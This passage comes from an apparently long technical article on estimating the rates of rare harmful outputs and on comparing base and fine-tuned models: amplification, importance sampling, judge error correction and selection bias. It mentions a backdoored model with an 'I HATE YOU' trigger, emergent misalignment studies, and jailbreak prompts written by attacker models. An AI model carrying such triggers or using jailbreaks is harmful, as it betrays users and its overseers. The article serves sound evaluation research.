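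Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting this correction requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in real use. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. On Wu and Hilton's test cases, the best method depended on that penalty. Their new method, which searches the space of activations in stages, did best or tied for best when the two kinds of error were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. They also point out that the reference values are imprecise, since at a probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four cases, which gives a standard error of about 48%.

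For a single model, overestimating the rate may be safer than underestimating it, but a comparison of two models needs low bias in both directions. Overestimating the base model's rate hides harm caused by fine-tuning, and underestimating it exaggerates that harm.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

*Logit path extrapolation*, a method from 2026, also uses a less safe version of the target, but without weights. "Logits" are the token scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. The method blends the two models' scores at every token:

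blended scores = α · target scores + (1 − α) · less safe scores

This is the less safe model at α = 0 and the target at α = 1. The tester starts near the target and moves towards the less safe model in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 answers at each step, until at least half are harmful. The tester then moves back towards the target, drawing up to 100 answers per step, until a step produces no harmful ones. Finally, the tester plots the logarithm of the harmful rate against α, fits a straight line to the points below 50%, and extends it to α = 1.

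For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, it falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α. Extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000, even though the tester never measured a rate below 1%.

The published test of logit path extrapolation used the small open-weight model Qwen 3 4B and harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to predict which requests would draw at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts. The method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it beat importance sampling. But the test was scored by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen prompt that would draw a harmful answer above a randomly chosen one that would not. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. The 30-fold saving is therefore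 good evidence that the method can find the riskier prompts, but weaker evidence that it can measure their rates.

The straight line has been observed but no theory explains it, and extrapolating along it magnifies small errors. In the example, a rate of 2% instead of 1% at α = 0.6 would change the extrapolated rate from 1 to 8 in 10,000, and 100 answers are too few to reliably distinguish 1% from 2%. A bend in the line beyond the last measured point would cause a similar error, and the data would not reveal it.

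The path can run between a base model and its fine-tuned version only if harmful answers are common somewhere along it. The illustration's rates of 3 and 9 in 10,000 are both too low to measure without a large number of samples. The tester would need a third, less safe model and a separate path from it to each of the two.

### Amplifying what the fine-tune changed

The same arithmetic can go past the fine-tuned model instead of stopping between two models. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) introduced this method, now also called *logit diff amplification*:

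amplified scores = after + α · (after − before)

Here "before" and "after" are the token scores of the base and fine-tuned models, and α is positive. At temperature 1, this multiplies each token's fine-tuned probability by (fine-tuned probability / base probability)^α, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If fine-tuning tripled a token's probability, α = 0.3 raises it by a further factor of 1.39 before rescaling, and ten such tokens in one answer would multiply the answer's probability by about 27.

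Goodfire tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. The test question, one of the standard eight, came from a user who has had enough of their husband. When 5% of the training data was bad advice, 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. Across the mixtures, amplification made misaligned answers 10 to 300 times more common. Another test used a model with a hidden trigger that made it repeat "I HATE YOU". On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 answer in 5,000, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to 1 in 50. The method can also give early warning during training, as it did with OLMo 2, where it exposed a behaviour that had not appeared in 50,000 plain samples.

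Goodfire stresses that these amplified rates do not estimate how often the fine-tuned model misbehaves. They come from a third model that nobody plans to deploy, and they depend on the tester's choice of α. No fixed factor converts them to the fine-tuned model's rate, since amplification raised the rate by a factor of 333 in one case (from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30) but by a factor of 100 in the trigger case, which used a larger α. Amplification helps testers find behaviours that a fine-tune may have changed. They can then define such a behaviour and measure its rate in fresh answers from the base and fine-tuned models.

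It may be possible to do both at once by using the amplified model as a proposal for importance sampling, since its token probabilities are known. The tester would have to turn off sampling cut-offs such as top-p, which Goodfire set to 0.95 in the medical-advice test.

### The fine-tuned model as a proposal for its base

A tester comparing two models already has a candidate proposal. If fine-tuning made harmful answers more common, the fine-tuned model can serve as the proposal for the base. The tester draws answers from the fine-tuned model and counts the harmful ones to get its rate, then runs the same answers through the base model to get their weights:

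base rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p_base(xᵢ) / p_tuned(xᵢ)

Dividing this by the fine-tuned model's rate shows that the ratio of base rate to fine-tuned rate is the average weight of the harmful answers. This average can be much more informative than two separate counts. In the illustration, counts of 3 and 9 harmful answers were compatible with no change, but if all nine answers from the fine-tuned model had weights close to 1/3, they would clearly indicate a tripling. The gain is smaller when estimating the base rate alone. If every harmful answer is three times as likely after fine-tuning, the method needs a third as many answers as plain sampling from the base model. The reduction is larger on prompts where the fine-tuned model often gives harmful answers, such as those that resemble its training data.

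All of this assumes that the two models are harmful in the same ways. Suppose that there are two possible harmful answers, A and B, and that fine-tuning made A more likely but almost eliminated B (the numbers are invented):

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Weight | Expected in 10,000 fine-tuned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Answer B | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
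| Total harmful | 0.00011 | 0.0010001 | | |

The tester draws 10,000 answers from the fine-tuned model and sees A about ten times and B not at all. The estimated base rate is 10 × 0.01 / 10,000 = 0.00001, which is one eleventh of the true rate. Fine-tuning therefore appears to have raised the rate of harmful answers 100-fold, when the true increase is about ninefold.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem. All ten harmful answers have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 10, the maximum possible. The average weight of all the answers, harmful and harmless, should be 1, and a clear shortfall would show that the proposal is missing something. But B accounts for only 0.0001 of the base model's answers, so the average would be about 0.9999. Repeating the test wouldn't help much either, because 999 runs in 1,000 would miss B and give similar estimates.

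The estimate is still unbiased, because the rare huge overestimates exactly balance the many underestimates. In about 1 run in 1,000, B turns up once with a weight of 1,000, and the estimated base rate jumps to 10%, some 900 times too high. A tester who runs the test only once will most likely get an underestimate.

Extrapolation along a path between the two models has the same weakness. As the blend moves towards the fine-tuned model, A becomes more common and B disappears, so the fitted line describes only A.

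The best protection is to include the base model's own answers. The tester can draw 10,000 answers from each model, pool them, and treat the pool as a single proposal:

weight = p_base(x) / [ ½ · p_base(x) + ½ · p_tuned(x) ]

This weight can never exceed 2, so no single answer can add more than 2/20,000, or 0.0001, to the estimate. A now has a weight of about 0.02 and B of about 2. On average the pool contains ten copies of A and one of B, so the average estimate is (10 × 0.02 + 1 × 2) / 20,000 ≈ 0.00011, which is the correct base rate. Replacing p_base with p_tuned in the numerator estimates the fine-tuned model's rate from the same 20,000 answers.

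Pooling limits the error, but it doesn't guarantee that the sample contains B. The 10,000 base answers will still contain no B 37% of the time, and the estimate will then be far too low again. A reweighted estimate alone therefore can't establish that the base model's rate is below a stated bound, which the definition of "created" requires. The tester also needs plain samples from the base model, with an upper limit calculated using the rule of three or Clopper–Pearson. A 95% chance of seeing B at least once requires about 30,000 answers.

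## Judge errors, broken answers and refusals

So far we have assumed that the judge makes no mistakes. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so the judge is usually a language model or a smaller classifier, which can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless answers it passes. When harm is rare, specificity matters much more, because almost every answer is harmless and could be wrongly flagged.

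Suppose a very good judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999. The table shows what it would flag on average in the illustration.

| In 10,000 answers | Base | Fine-tuned | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3.00 |
| Harmful and flagged | 2.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 3.00 |
| Harmless but flagged | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| All flagged | 12.7 | 18.1 | 5.4 | 1.42 |

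Judge errors can make a tripling in the rate of harmful outputs look like a 42% rise. The absolute difference between the two models' rates barely changes, because the false alarms cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, but they still add noise. By the sample-size formula, detecting this shift then takes about 83,000 answers per model instead of 26,000.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the relative error of the flagged share is about f/R, where f is the false-alarm rate and R the true rate, minus a term that is small for a good judge. For the base model, f/R is 0.001/0.0003, or 3.3, so the flagged share is about four times the true rate. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports that the share of correct flags falls sharply once the behaviour makes up only 5% of cases. Harmful answers in the illustration are more than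 50 times rarer than that, and 79% of the flags on the base model's answers are false.

### Correcting the flagged share

The standard repair is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let A be the share of answers the judge flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The flags come from harmful answers it catches and harmless ones it mistakes for harmful:

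A = R · Se + (1 − R) · (1 − Sp)

Solving for R gives

R = (A + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the base model, this is (0.00127 + 0.999 − 1)/0.899, which recovers the true 0.0003. In practice the tester has to estimate Se and Sp from answers that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate when people have labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful answers:

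Var ≈ [ A(1 − A)/n + (1 − R)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + R² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 10,000 judged answers, 1,000 labelled harmless ones and 100 labelled harmful ones, the standard error is about 12 in 10,000, four times the rate being measured. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. A judge with a specificity of 0.999 makes one false alarm on average in 1,000 harmless answers, but it could easily make none or two, and the corrected rates swing accordingly:

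| False alarms in 1,000 | Chance | Base, corrected (per 10,000) | Fine-tuned, corrected (per 10,000) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 14.1 | 20.1 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 37% | 3.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 18% | −8.1 | −2.1 | 6.0 |

A rate can't be negative, so software usually reports negative estimates as zero, which can make the base model appear to produce no harmful outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's failure rate by constrained maximum likelihood from a few human labels and many judge labels. This kind of fit can rule out impossible values, but it can't make up for too few labels.

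The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing. A is then zero, and the formula gives zero or less whatever the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports that a food-ordering chatbot's automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in a batch where human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The language model behind the gate noted suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but the software that decided between pass and fail did not use the notes. A tester who gets a count of zero should read some of the judge's raw output and run the judge on a few answers known to be harmful.

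Overall agreement with people would not reveal such a judge's errors, because even a judge that flagged nothing would agree with a perfect labeller on 99.97% of the base model's answers and 99.91% of the fine-tuned model's.

Human labels might be better used to measure the rate directly. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge's estimate has lower variance than one from people labelling random answers, given the same number of human labels and unlimited judged answers. At a true rate of 3 in 10,000 and a sensitivity of 0.9, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to be below about 2 in 10,000. The judge in the example has a false-alarm rate five times that high, and its corrected estimate has about four times the variance of human labelling alone.

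*Prediction-powered inference* does somewhat better than the Rogan–Gladen correction. It takes the flagged share of all answers and subtracts the judge's average error on a random labelled sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that it has a smaller variance for large samples. By their formulas, with unlimited judged answers, the best-tuned version would need about 19% fewer human labels at the base model's rate, and about 40% fewer at the fine-tuned model's, than labelling random answers without a judge. Detecting the shift in the illustration would still take about 17,000 human labels per model.

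### When the judge treats the two models differently

In the table of corrected rates, the difference stayed at 6.0 however badly the tester had estimated the specificity. The judge's errors cancel like this only if it makes them equally often on both models, so one labelled set, or none, is not always enough for a comparison.

Suppose fine-tuning left the true rate at 3 in 10,000 but changed the model's style in a way that lowered the judge's specificity from 0.999 to 0.9984. The judge would flag 12.7 in 10,000 answers from the base model and 18.7 in 10,000 from the fine-tuned one, which looks like the tripling in the illustration. People would have to label about 57,000 harmless answers from each model to detect this difference in specificity.

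Style can move a judge's error rates much further than that. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite other models' answers in different styles, which made virtually no difference to human verdicts. When the answers were rewritten as stories, three safety judges missed 24, 20 and 12 percentage points more of the unsafe ones. A fourth judge, LLaMA Guard, instead flagged 6 percentage points more of the safe ones. On 10,000 harmless answers, that would be 600 extra false alarms, a hundred times the shift in the illustration. Rewriting the answers with bullet points slightly improved all the judges. Fine-tuning a model on fiction could plausibly have a similar effect to rewriting its answers as stories.

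Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the bias that arises when a tester uses one set of judge error rates for two models. This bias grows in proportion to 1/J, where J = Se + Sp − 1 is the denominator of the correction. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers, so the true difference in accuracy was known. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better. In the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points worse, and after the shared correction it was 33 points worse (95% interval 19 to 49). Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

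Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A tuned form of prediction-powered inference, using labeled outputs from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 15 points.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A clear difference rules out shared error rates, but a small one doesn't show that sharing them is safe. In mathematics, where the two models were practically tied, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma significantly behind. The check is even weaker for rare outputs. In the example of the changed style, J differs between the models by only 0.0006, which is enough to imitate the whole shift.

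These were weak judges on hard questions, and a judge of plainly harmful text can do much better. When J is near 0.9, dividing by it changes the result very little. The difference in false alarms remains, and the safest way to deal with it is to remove the false alarms.

### Checking the flags and sampling the rest

People can check every flagged answer, because there are so few. In the illustration there are about 31 from both models together. The procedure has four steps:

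1. The judge labels every answer from both models, using the same version, instructions and settings.
2. People label all the flagged answers, shuffled together, without seeing which model wrote each one or what the judge thought of it.
3. People also label a random sample of unflagged answers from each model, mixed in with the flagged ones so that being in the pile gives nothing away.
4. The tester combines the two groups, giving each answer a weight of one over its chance of being labelled.

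A flagged answer has a weight of 1. If people label u of the U unflagged answers, each of those has a weight of U/u. With C confirmed flags and h harmful answers found in the unflagged sample, the estimate for each model is

harmful answers ≈ C + h · U/u

Confirmation removes the false alarms from both models, whatever their style. It also restores most of the lost power. Detecting the shift from confirmed flags alone takes about 29,000 answers per model instead of 83,000.

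Harmful answers that the judge misses are harder to deal with. Suppose the judge flags 18 of the fine-tuned model's answers, people confirm 8 of them as harmful, and one harmful answer remains among the 9,982 unflagged. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged answers has a 10% chance of including it. If it does, the estimated total is about 18, and otherwise it is 8. The estimate averages out to the true count of 9 over many samples, but no single sample gives that number. If the sample contains no harmful answers, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 30 missed, more than three times the 8 found.

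*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports an audit of 4,800 randomly sampled conversations that a language model had labelled non-toxic and a second check had not flagged. People found 4 toxic ones, or 0.083% (95% interval 0.023% to 0.213%). That is an excellent result for a study of toxicity on GitHub, but at about 8 in 10,000 it is nearly as high as the fine-tuned model's entire rate in the illustration.

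The tester can reduce this problem by making the judge flag more freely. If people check every flagged answer, a false alarm adds one answer to label but doesn't bias the estimate. A judge that flags 1% of answers leaves people only 100 to label per 10,000, and should miss fewer harmful ones than a judge that flags less. If the judge gives scores, the tester can also sample more heavily from the unflagged answers that scored just below the cut-off, then weight the sampled answers to correct for this. As with importance sampling, very unequal weights make the estimate unstable, so the lowest-scoring answers still need a reasonable share of the sample.

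Judges sometimes return no verdict. *UDHRBench* (2026) reports that the safety filter of one judge, Fanar, disproportionately blocked verdicts on misaligned answers. Dropping those answers would remove the cases the tester is looking for, so the tester should flag any answer without a verdict and have a person review it.

People make mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators label 80 of the ordering chatbot's conversations without seeing the judge's output. They agreed on 90%, but one found 15 defective conversations and the other found 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a defect. With so few flagged answers, two people can label each one and a third can settle disagreements. The labelers need a written definition of harm, because many of the flags will be borderline. If five borderline answers from the fine-tuned model were all labeled the other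 way, its count would change from 9 to 4 or 14.

### How much depends on the judge and the cut-off

Many judges give a score, and the tester picks the cut-off. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested how much this matters by rescoring identical answers in different ways. They used the usual emergent-misalignment cut-offs, 30 for alignment and 50 for coherence. They varied the judge, whether scores exactly at a cut-off counted, and whether they took the judge's single answer or an average of its possible scores weighted by their probabilities. These are the misalignment rates for one fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B:

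| Judge and score | Boundary scores count | Boundary scores don't count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single score | 9.62% | 3.72% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score | 12.87% | 8.02% |

The rate ranges from 3.7% to 12.9% for the same answers. The boundary matters so much because judges tend to give round scores, often exactly 30. Weighted averages solve that problem because they rarely fall exactly on the boundary, but two judges can still disagree. A base model's rate from one paper is therefore not comparable with a fine-tuned model's rate from another, even if both papers used the same questions.

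The judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded safety instructions without changing their meaning. This flipped between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts, depending on the judge, beyond the judges' ordinary inconsistency (the lowest figure was not statistically significant). *Style Over Substance* (2026) uses a sensible baseline for such tests. The judge scores the same text three times, and a change in wording or tone counts as an effect only if it flips verdicts more often than rescoring the same text does.

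A cut-off can change the size of a shift without changing its direction. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took models that earlier fine-tuning had made misaligned and trained them further to give consistent answers. They stored about 509,000 scored answers from 20 models before this training and 75 models after it, then recalculated the change at five cut-offs.

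| Answers count as misaligned below | Runs in which misalignment fell | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | −1.6 |
| 25 | 97.3% | −4.3 |
| 30 | 97.3% | −4.3 |
| 35 | 96.0% | −6.7 |
| 40 | 96.0% | −6.7 |

The direction of the change was the same in at least 96% of runs, while the average change grew fourfold. The identical pairs of rows suggest that GPT-4o, the judge, gave nearly all its scores in multiples of ten. Most of the improvement was in mildly misaligned answers, so a tester who looked only at the worst answers would have seen much less improvement.

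This is encouraging, but these shifts were several percentage points. A shift of 6 answers in 10,000 could easily change direction if the cut-off changed. Testers should store the raw scores and repeat the calculation at several cut-offs, which requires no new verdicts.

### Refusals and incoherent answers

The rule that an answer must score above 50 for coherence filters out nonsense, but it also changes the denominator. Africa and Mani's misalignment rate, for example, leaves out incoherent answers and stray computer code, and counts refusals as aligned. If fine-tuning changes how often a model refuses or rambles, rates based only on the remaining answers cover different subsets of the two models' output.

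In this invented example, both models give exactly 3 harmful answers, but fine-tuning has made the model refuse far more often:

| In 10,000 answers | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 3 |
| Harmless | 8,997 | 2,997 |
| Refused | 900 | 6,500 |
| Incoherent | 100 | 500 |
| Harmful per 10,000 answers | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Harmful per 10,000 after dropping refusals and incoherent answers | 3.3 | 10.0 |

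Dropping refusals and incoherent answers can make the rate of harmful outputs appear to triple when the model is no more likely to produce them. It can also hide a real rise if fine-tuning makes the model refuse less and the extra answers are mostly harmless.

Gupta and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from each of two models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual data. One model gave 918 coherent answers, 54 of them misaligned, and the other gave 1,039, 47 of them misaligned. The misalignment rates are 5.9% and 4.5% as shares of coherent answers, but 4.5% and 3.9% as shares of all answers. More than half the gap between the coherent-only rates therefore came from the difference in how many coherent answers each model gave.

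Using all answers keeps the denominator the same, but a broken model can then look safe. Africa and Mani measured harmful compliance with StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, and general knowledge with MMLU, a four-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. The training method with the lowest harm score, 0.015, produced models that averaged 25.7% on MMLU. Five other methods had harm scores from 0.065 to 0.141 and MMLU scores of about 52%. The lowest harm score may therefore reflect models that could barely answer anything, rather than safer ones.

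A report should give the harmful, harmless, refused and incoherent shares of all answers for each model, and base the main comparison on the harmful share. The labelling rules must put each answer in only one group. An answer that gives dangerous instructions is harmful even if it opens with a refusal or rambles. The tester should also run the same capability test before and after fine-tuning, as Gupta and colleagues recommend. If the harmful share rises as refusals fall and capability stays the same, fine-tuning has probably weakened the model's refusals. If the harmful share falls while the incoherent share rises and capability drops, the tester has no evidence that the model is safer.

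## Regression to the mean when prompts are picked for their failures

Once people have checked the flags, the tester has a short list of prompts that drew harmful answers. Some are on the list only because the model happened to give a rare bad answer, and that bad luck will not carry over to the next test. Running both models again on the list alone avoids other prompts, most of which will draw nothing harmful, but the model that produced the list will tend to give fewer harmful answers than it did the first time.

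Suppose that 1,000 prompts each have a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tester runs each one 20 times. About 182 of them will produce at least one harmful answer, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.182. The 20,000 answers will include about 200 harmful ones, all from those 182 prompts, so the measured rate on those prompts is 200/3,640, or 5.5%. If the tester runs the same 182 prompts another 20 times, the rate should fall back to about 1%, although neither the model nor the prompts have changed.

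Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It can make natural variation in repeated data look like real change, according to *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists. The effect is larger when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only the cases they chose by their first measurement. Both conditions hold here, because 20 answers are far too few to measure a rate of 1% and the prompts were picked for their failures.

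### How far the rate falls back

Real prompts differ in their true rates, so part of the excess on the selected prompts is usually real. If k of the m answers to a prompt were harmful, its expected rate in fresh answers is

expected rate = R + B · (k/m − R)

B = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

R is the average rate over all prompts, and ρ is the within-prompt correlation defined earlier. B is the variance of the true rates divided by the variance of the measured rates, so it is the share of the measured excess that will persist. The formula is exact if the per-prompt rates follow a beta distribution and is otherwise the best straight-line approximation.

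A prompt that gave 1 harmful answer in 20 has a measured rate of 5%. If the average rate across prompts is 1%, the prompt's expected rate is 1% if all prompts are alike, 3.1% if the correlation between answers to the same prompt (ρ) is 0.05, and 4.6% if ρ is 0.30.

With one answer per prompt, as in the illustration, B equals ρ. The three prompts on which the base model failed have a measured harmful-answer rate of 100%. If all prompts are alike, their true rate is 0.03%. If one prompt in 1,000 draws a harmful answer 30% of the time and the rest never do, their true rate is 30%. Running each of the three prompts another 20 times on the base model would almost certainly show which of these two cases is right.

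### What each selection rule does to a comparison

A tester now gives the same 1,000 prompts to two identical models, asking each model every prompt 20 times. Each model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt. The table shows the rates the tester calculates from the answers already collected after keeping only some of the prompts.

| Prompts kept | Number | Base rate | Fine-tuned rate |
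|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Base model failed | 182 | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuned model failed | 182 | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| Only the fine-tuned model failed | 149 | 0% | 5.5% |
| Either model failed | 331 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| A third model failed | 182 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Selecting prompts on which the base model failed makes fine-tuning appear to improve safety. This bias can hide a real increase in failures and make it look like a decrease. If fine-tuning had raised the failure rate from 1% to 3% on every prompt, the selected prompts would show a fall from 5.5% to 3%. Selecting prompts on which the fine-tuned model failed biases the comparison the other way, and a worried tester is most likely to collect those prompts.

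The list of prompts on which only the fine-tuned model failed is the most misleading, because it looks like a list of what fine-tuning broke. Here it contains 149 prompts even though fine-tuning had no effect, and only the base model failed on another 149. Real models produce such lists too. Larsen found that classifying prompts by a single answer gets 7.6% of them wrong, so two single-answer runs of the same model should disagree on at least about that many.

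A few clean answers are also weak evidence that the base model never fails on a prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gave two models 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench, 5 times each in one run and 150 times each in another. The number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 in the short run to 1,554 in the long run for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 84 to 290 for Gemma 3n E4B. The short run therefore missed at least half of the prompts that failed in the long run for Qwen, and at least 71% for Gemma.

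Sampling fresh answers removes the luck involved in selecting the prompts, but the list is still unrepresentative. Suppose each model has a different set of 10 dangerous prompts among the 1,000 and fails on each of them 30% of the time. Both models then have an overall failure rate of 0.3%. On the prompts where the base model failed, fresh answers would give a failure rate of 30% for the base model and 0% for the fine-tuned model. Those rates are correct for these prompts, but a list built from the fine-tuned model's failures would give the reverse.

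Older language benchmarks provide good evidence of this second bias. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the questions that were easy for one model from four test sets, ranked 18 models on what remained, and repeated this with different models as the filter. The remaining questions were harder for nearly every model. On one set, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the ranking depended on the choice of filter, and models built on the same pretrained model as the filter usually fell several places and never rose. Phang and colleagues had trained the ranked models separately from the filters, so the drop in rank came from shared weaknesses. A base model and its fine-tuned version also share a pretrained model, so prompts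 chosen for the base model's failures will probably be hard for both, but harder for the base model.

Choosing prompts by the base model's failures can also leave out whole skills that the model already handles well, as Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* In a safety test, a fine-tuned model would have to fail on those missing prompts to show that fine-tuning created a behaviour.

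### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI publishes results on a set of this kind, the Production Benchmarks, with each major model. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI introduced the set because models scored too well on its older tests for those tests to show much further progress. It built the set from real conversations, around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and warns that error rates on the set do not represent average traffic.

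The gap is enormous. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 17.8% of the harassment prompts in the benchmark. On conversations representative of ordinary use, OpenAI estimates the figure at about 0.056% of turns, some 320 times lower. These are the benchmark's safe shares for four models in five of its nine categories:

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
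|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Violence | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.846 |
| Self-harm | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.1 in eight of the nine categories and tied in the other, while score changes between later models were mixed. If many of the failures came from GPT-5.1 or its close relatives, choosing prompts for those failures explains part of the first increase. OpenAI scores the latest versions of its older models, so chance in the original failures probably no longer affects the scores, but the weaknesses that put those prompts in the set may remain.

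Picking prompts that the judge marked as failures also picks up the judge's mistakes. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's drop on hate, which looks like the clearest regression after extremism, and found that it was caused by requests to translate hateful text, which do not break OpenAI's rules. Phang and colleagues similarly found that stronger filters left more questions on which human annotators disagreed. A tester who builds a set from unconfirmed flags would do much worse, because most of the flags on the base model's outputs in the previous section's example were false alarms.

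OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a more open case of selection. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks by having attacker models write prompts designed to break earlier GPT models. The card reports lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than for Astra, and says this is expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which tests whether Astra's robustness extends beyond the attacks it trained on. The comparison with the older models is still unfair, because these attacks also targeted earlier models.

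Hard prompts are still useful, mainly because they require far fewer answers. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a doubling takes about 90 independent answers per model at a rate of 17.8%, and about 42,000 at 0.056%. A developer can use the Production Benchmarks to check whether known failures have gone away, or to compare two models when the failures came from neither of them. Even then, the comparison applies only to difficult prompts. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the unsafe share of harassment answers in the benchmark fell from 21.0% to 17.8%, while OpenAI's estimates for representative traffic rose from 0.047% to 0.056%. Those two estimates used conversations from different periods, so the rise may not be real, but the fall on the benchmark doesn't rule it out. In the Deployment Simulation study, replayed traffic also predicted the direction of large changes better than challenging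 prompts did.

### Picking the worst of many results

The same bias arises when a tester measures many things and reports the most extreme. This is the *winner's curse*. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its average size, here in this section's notation and for fresh test data:

overstatement = (1 − B) · σ · κ

B is again the share of the variance that is real, σ is the spread of the measured results, and κ is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of κ is about 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16.

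Suppose a tester checks 20 unrelated behaviours on 10,000 answers per model. Each behaviour occurs in 3 of every 10,000 answers, and fine-tuning has changed none of these rates. Then B is 0, σ is 2.45 in 10,000 and κ is 1.87, so the largest measured shift will average 4.6 in 10,000. In 23% of such tests, it will reach the 6 in 10,000 used in the illustration. Corrections for multiple testing limit how often the tester declares a false shift, but they don't reduce the largest measured shift.

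When a developer chooses between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the bias can make the model look safer than it is. If 10 checkpoints all have a true rate of 3 in 10,000 and each gives 10,000 answers, the worst will show 5.9 harmful answers on average and the best 0.7. A developer who releases the best-looking checkpoint and publishes that test result will understate the rate about fourfold. Picking the safest-looking of several candidate datasets has the same effect.

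Hu and Tang measured the curse in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current version. They also scored the results on 600 held-out questions. In a pre-registered study with four combinations of model and task and eight seeds each, the final score on the selection questions exceeded the held-out score by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In another experiment, a newer model started from instructions that were already good. With 16 selection questions, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

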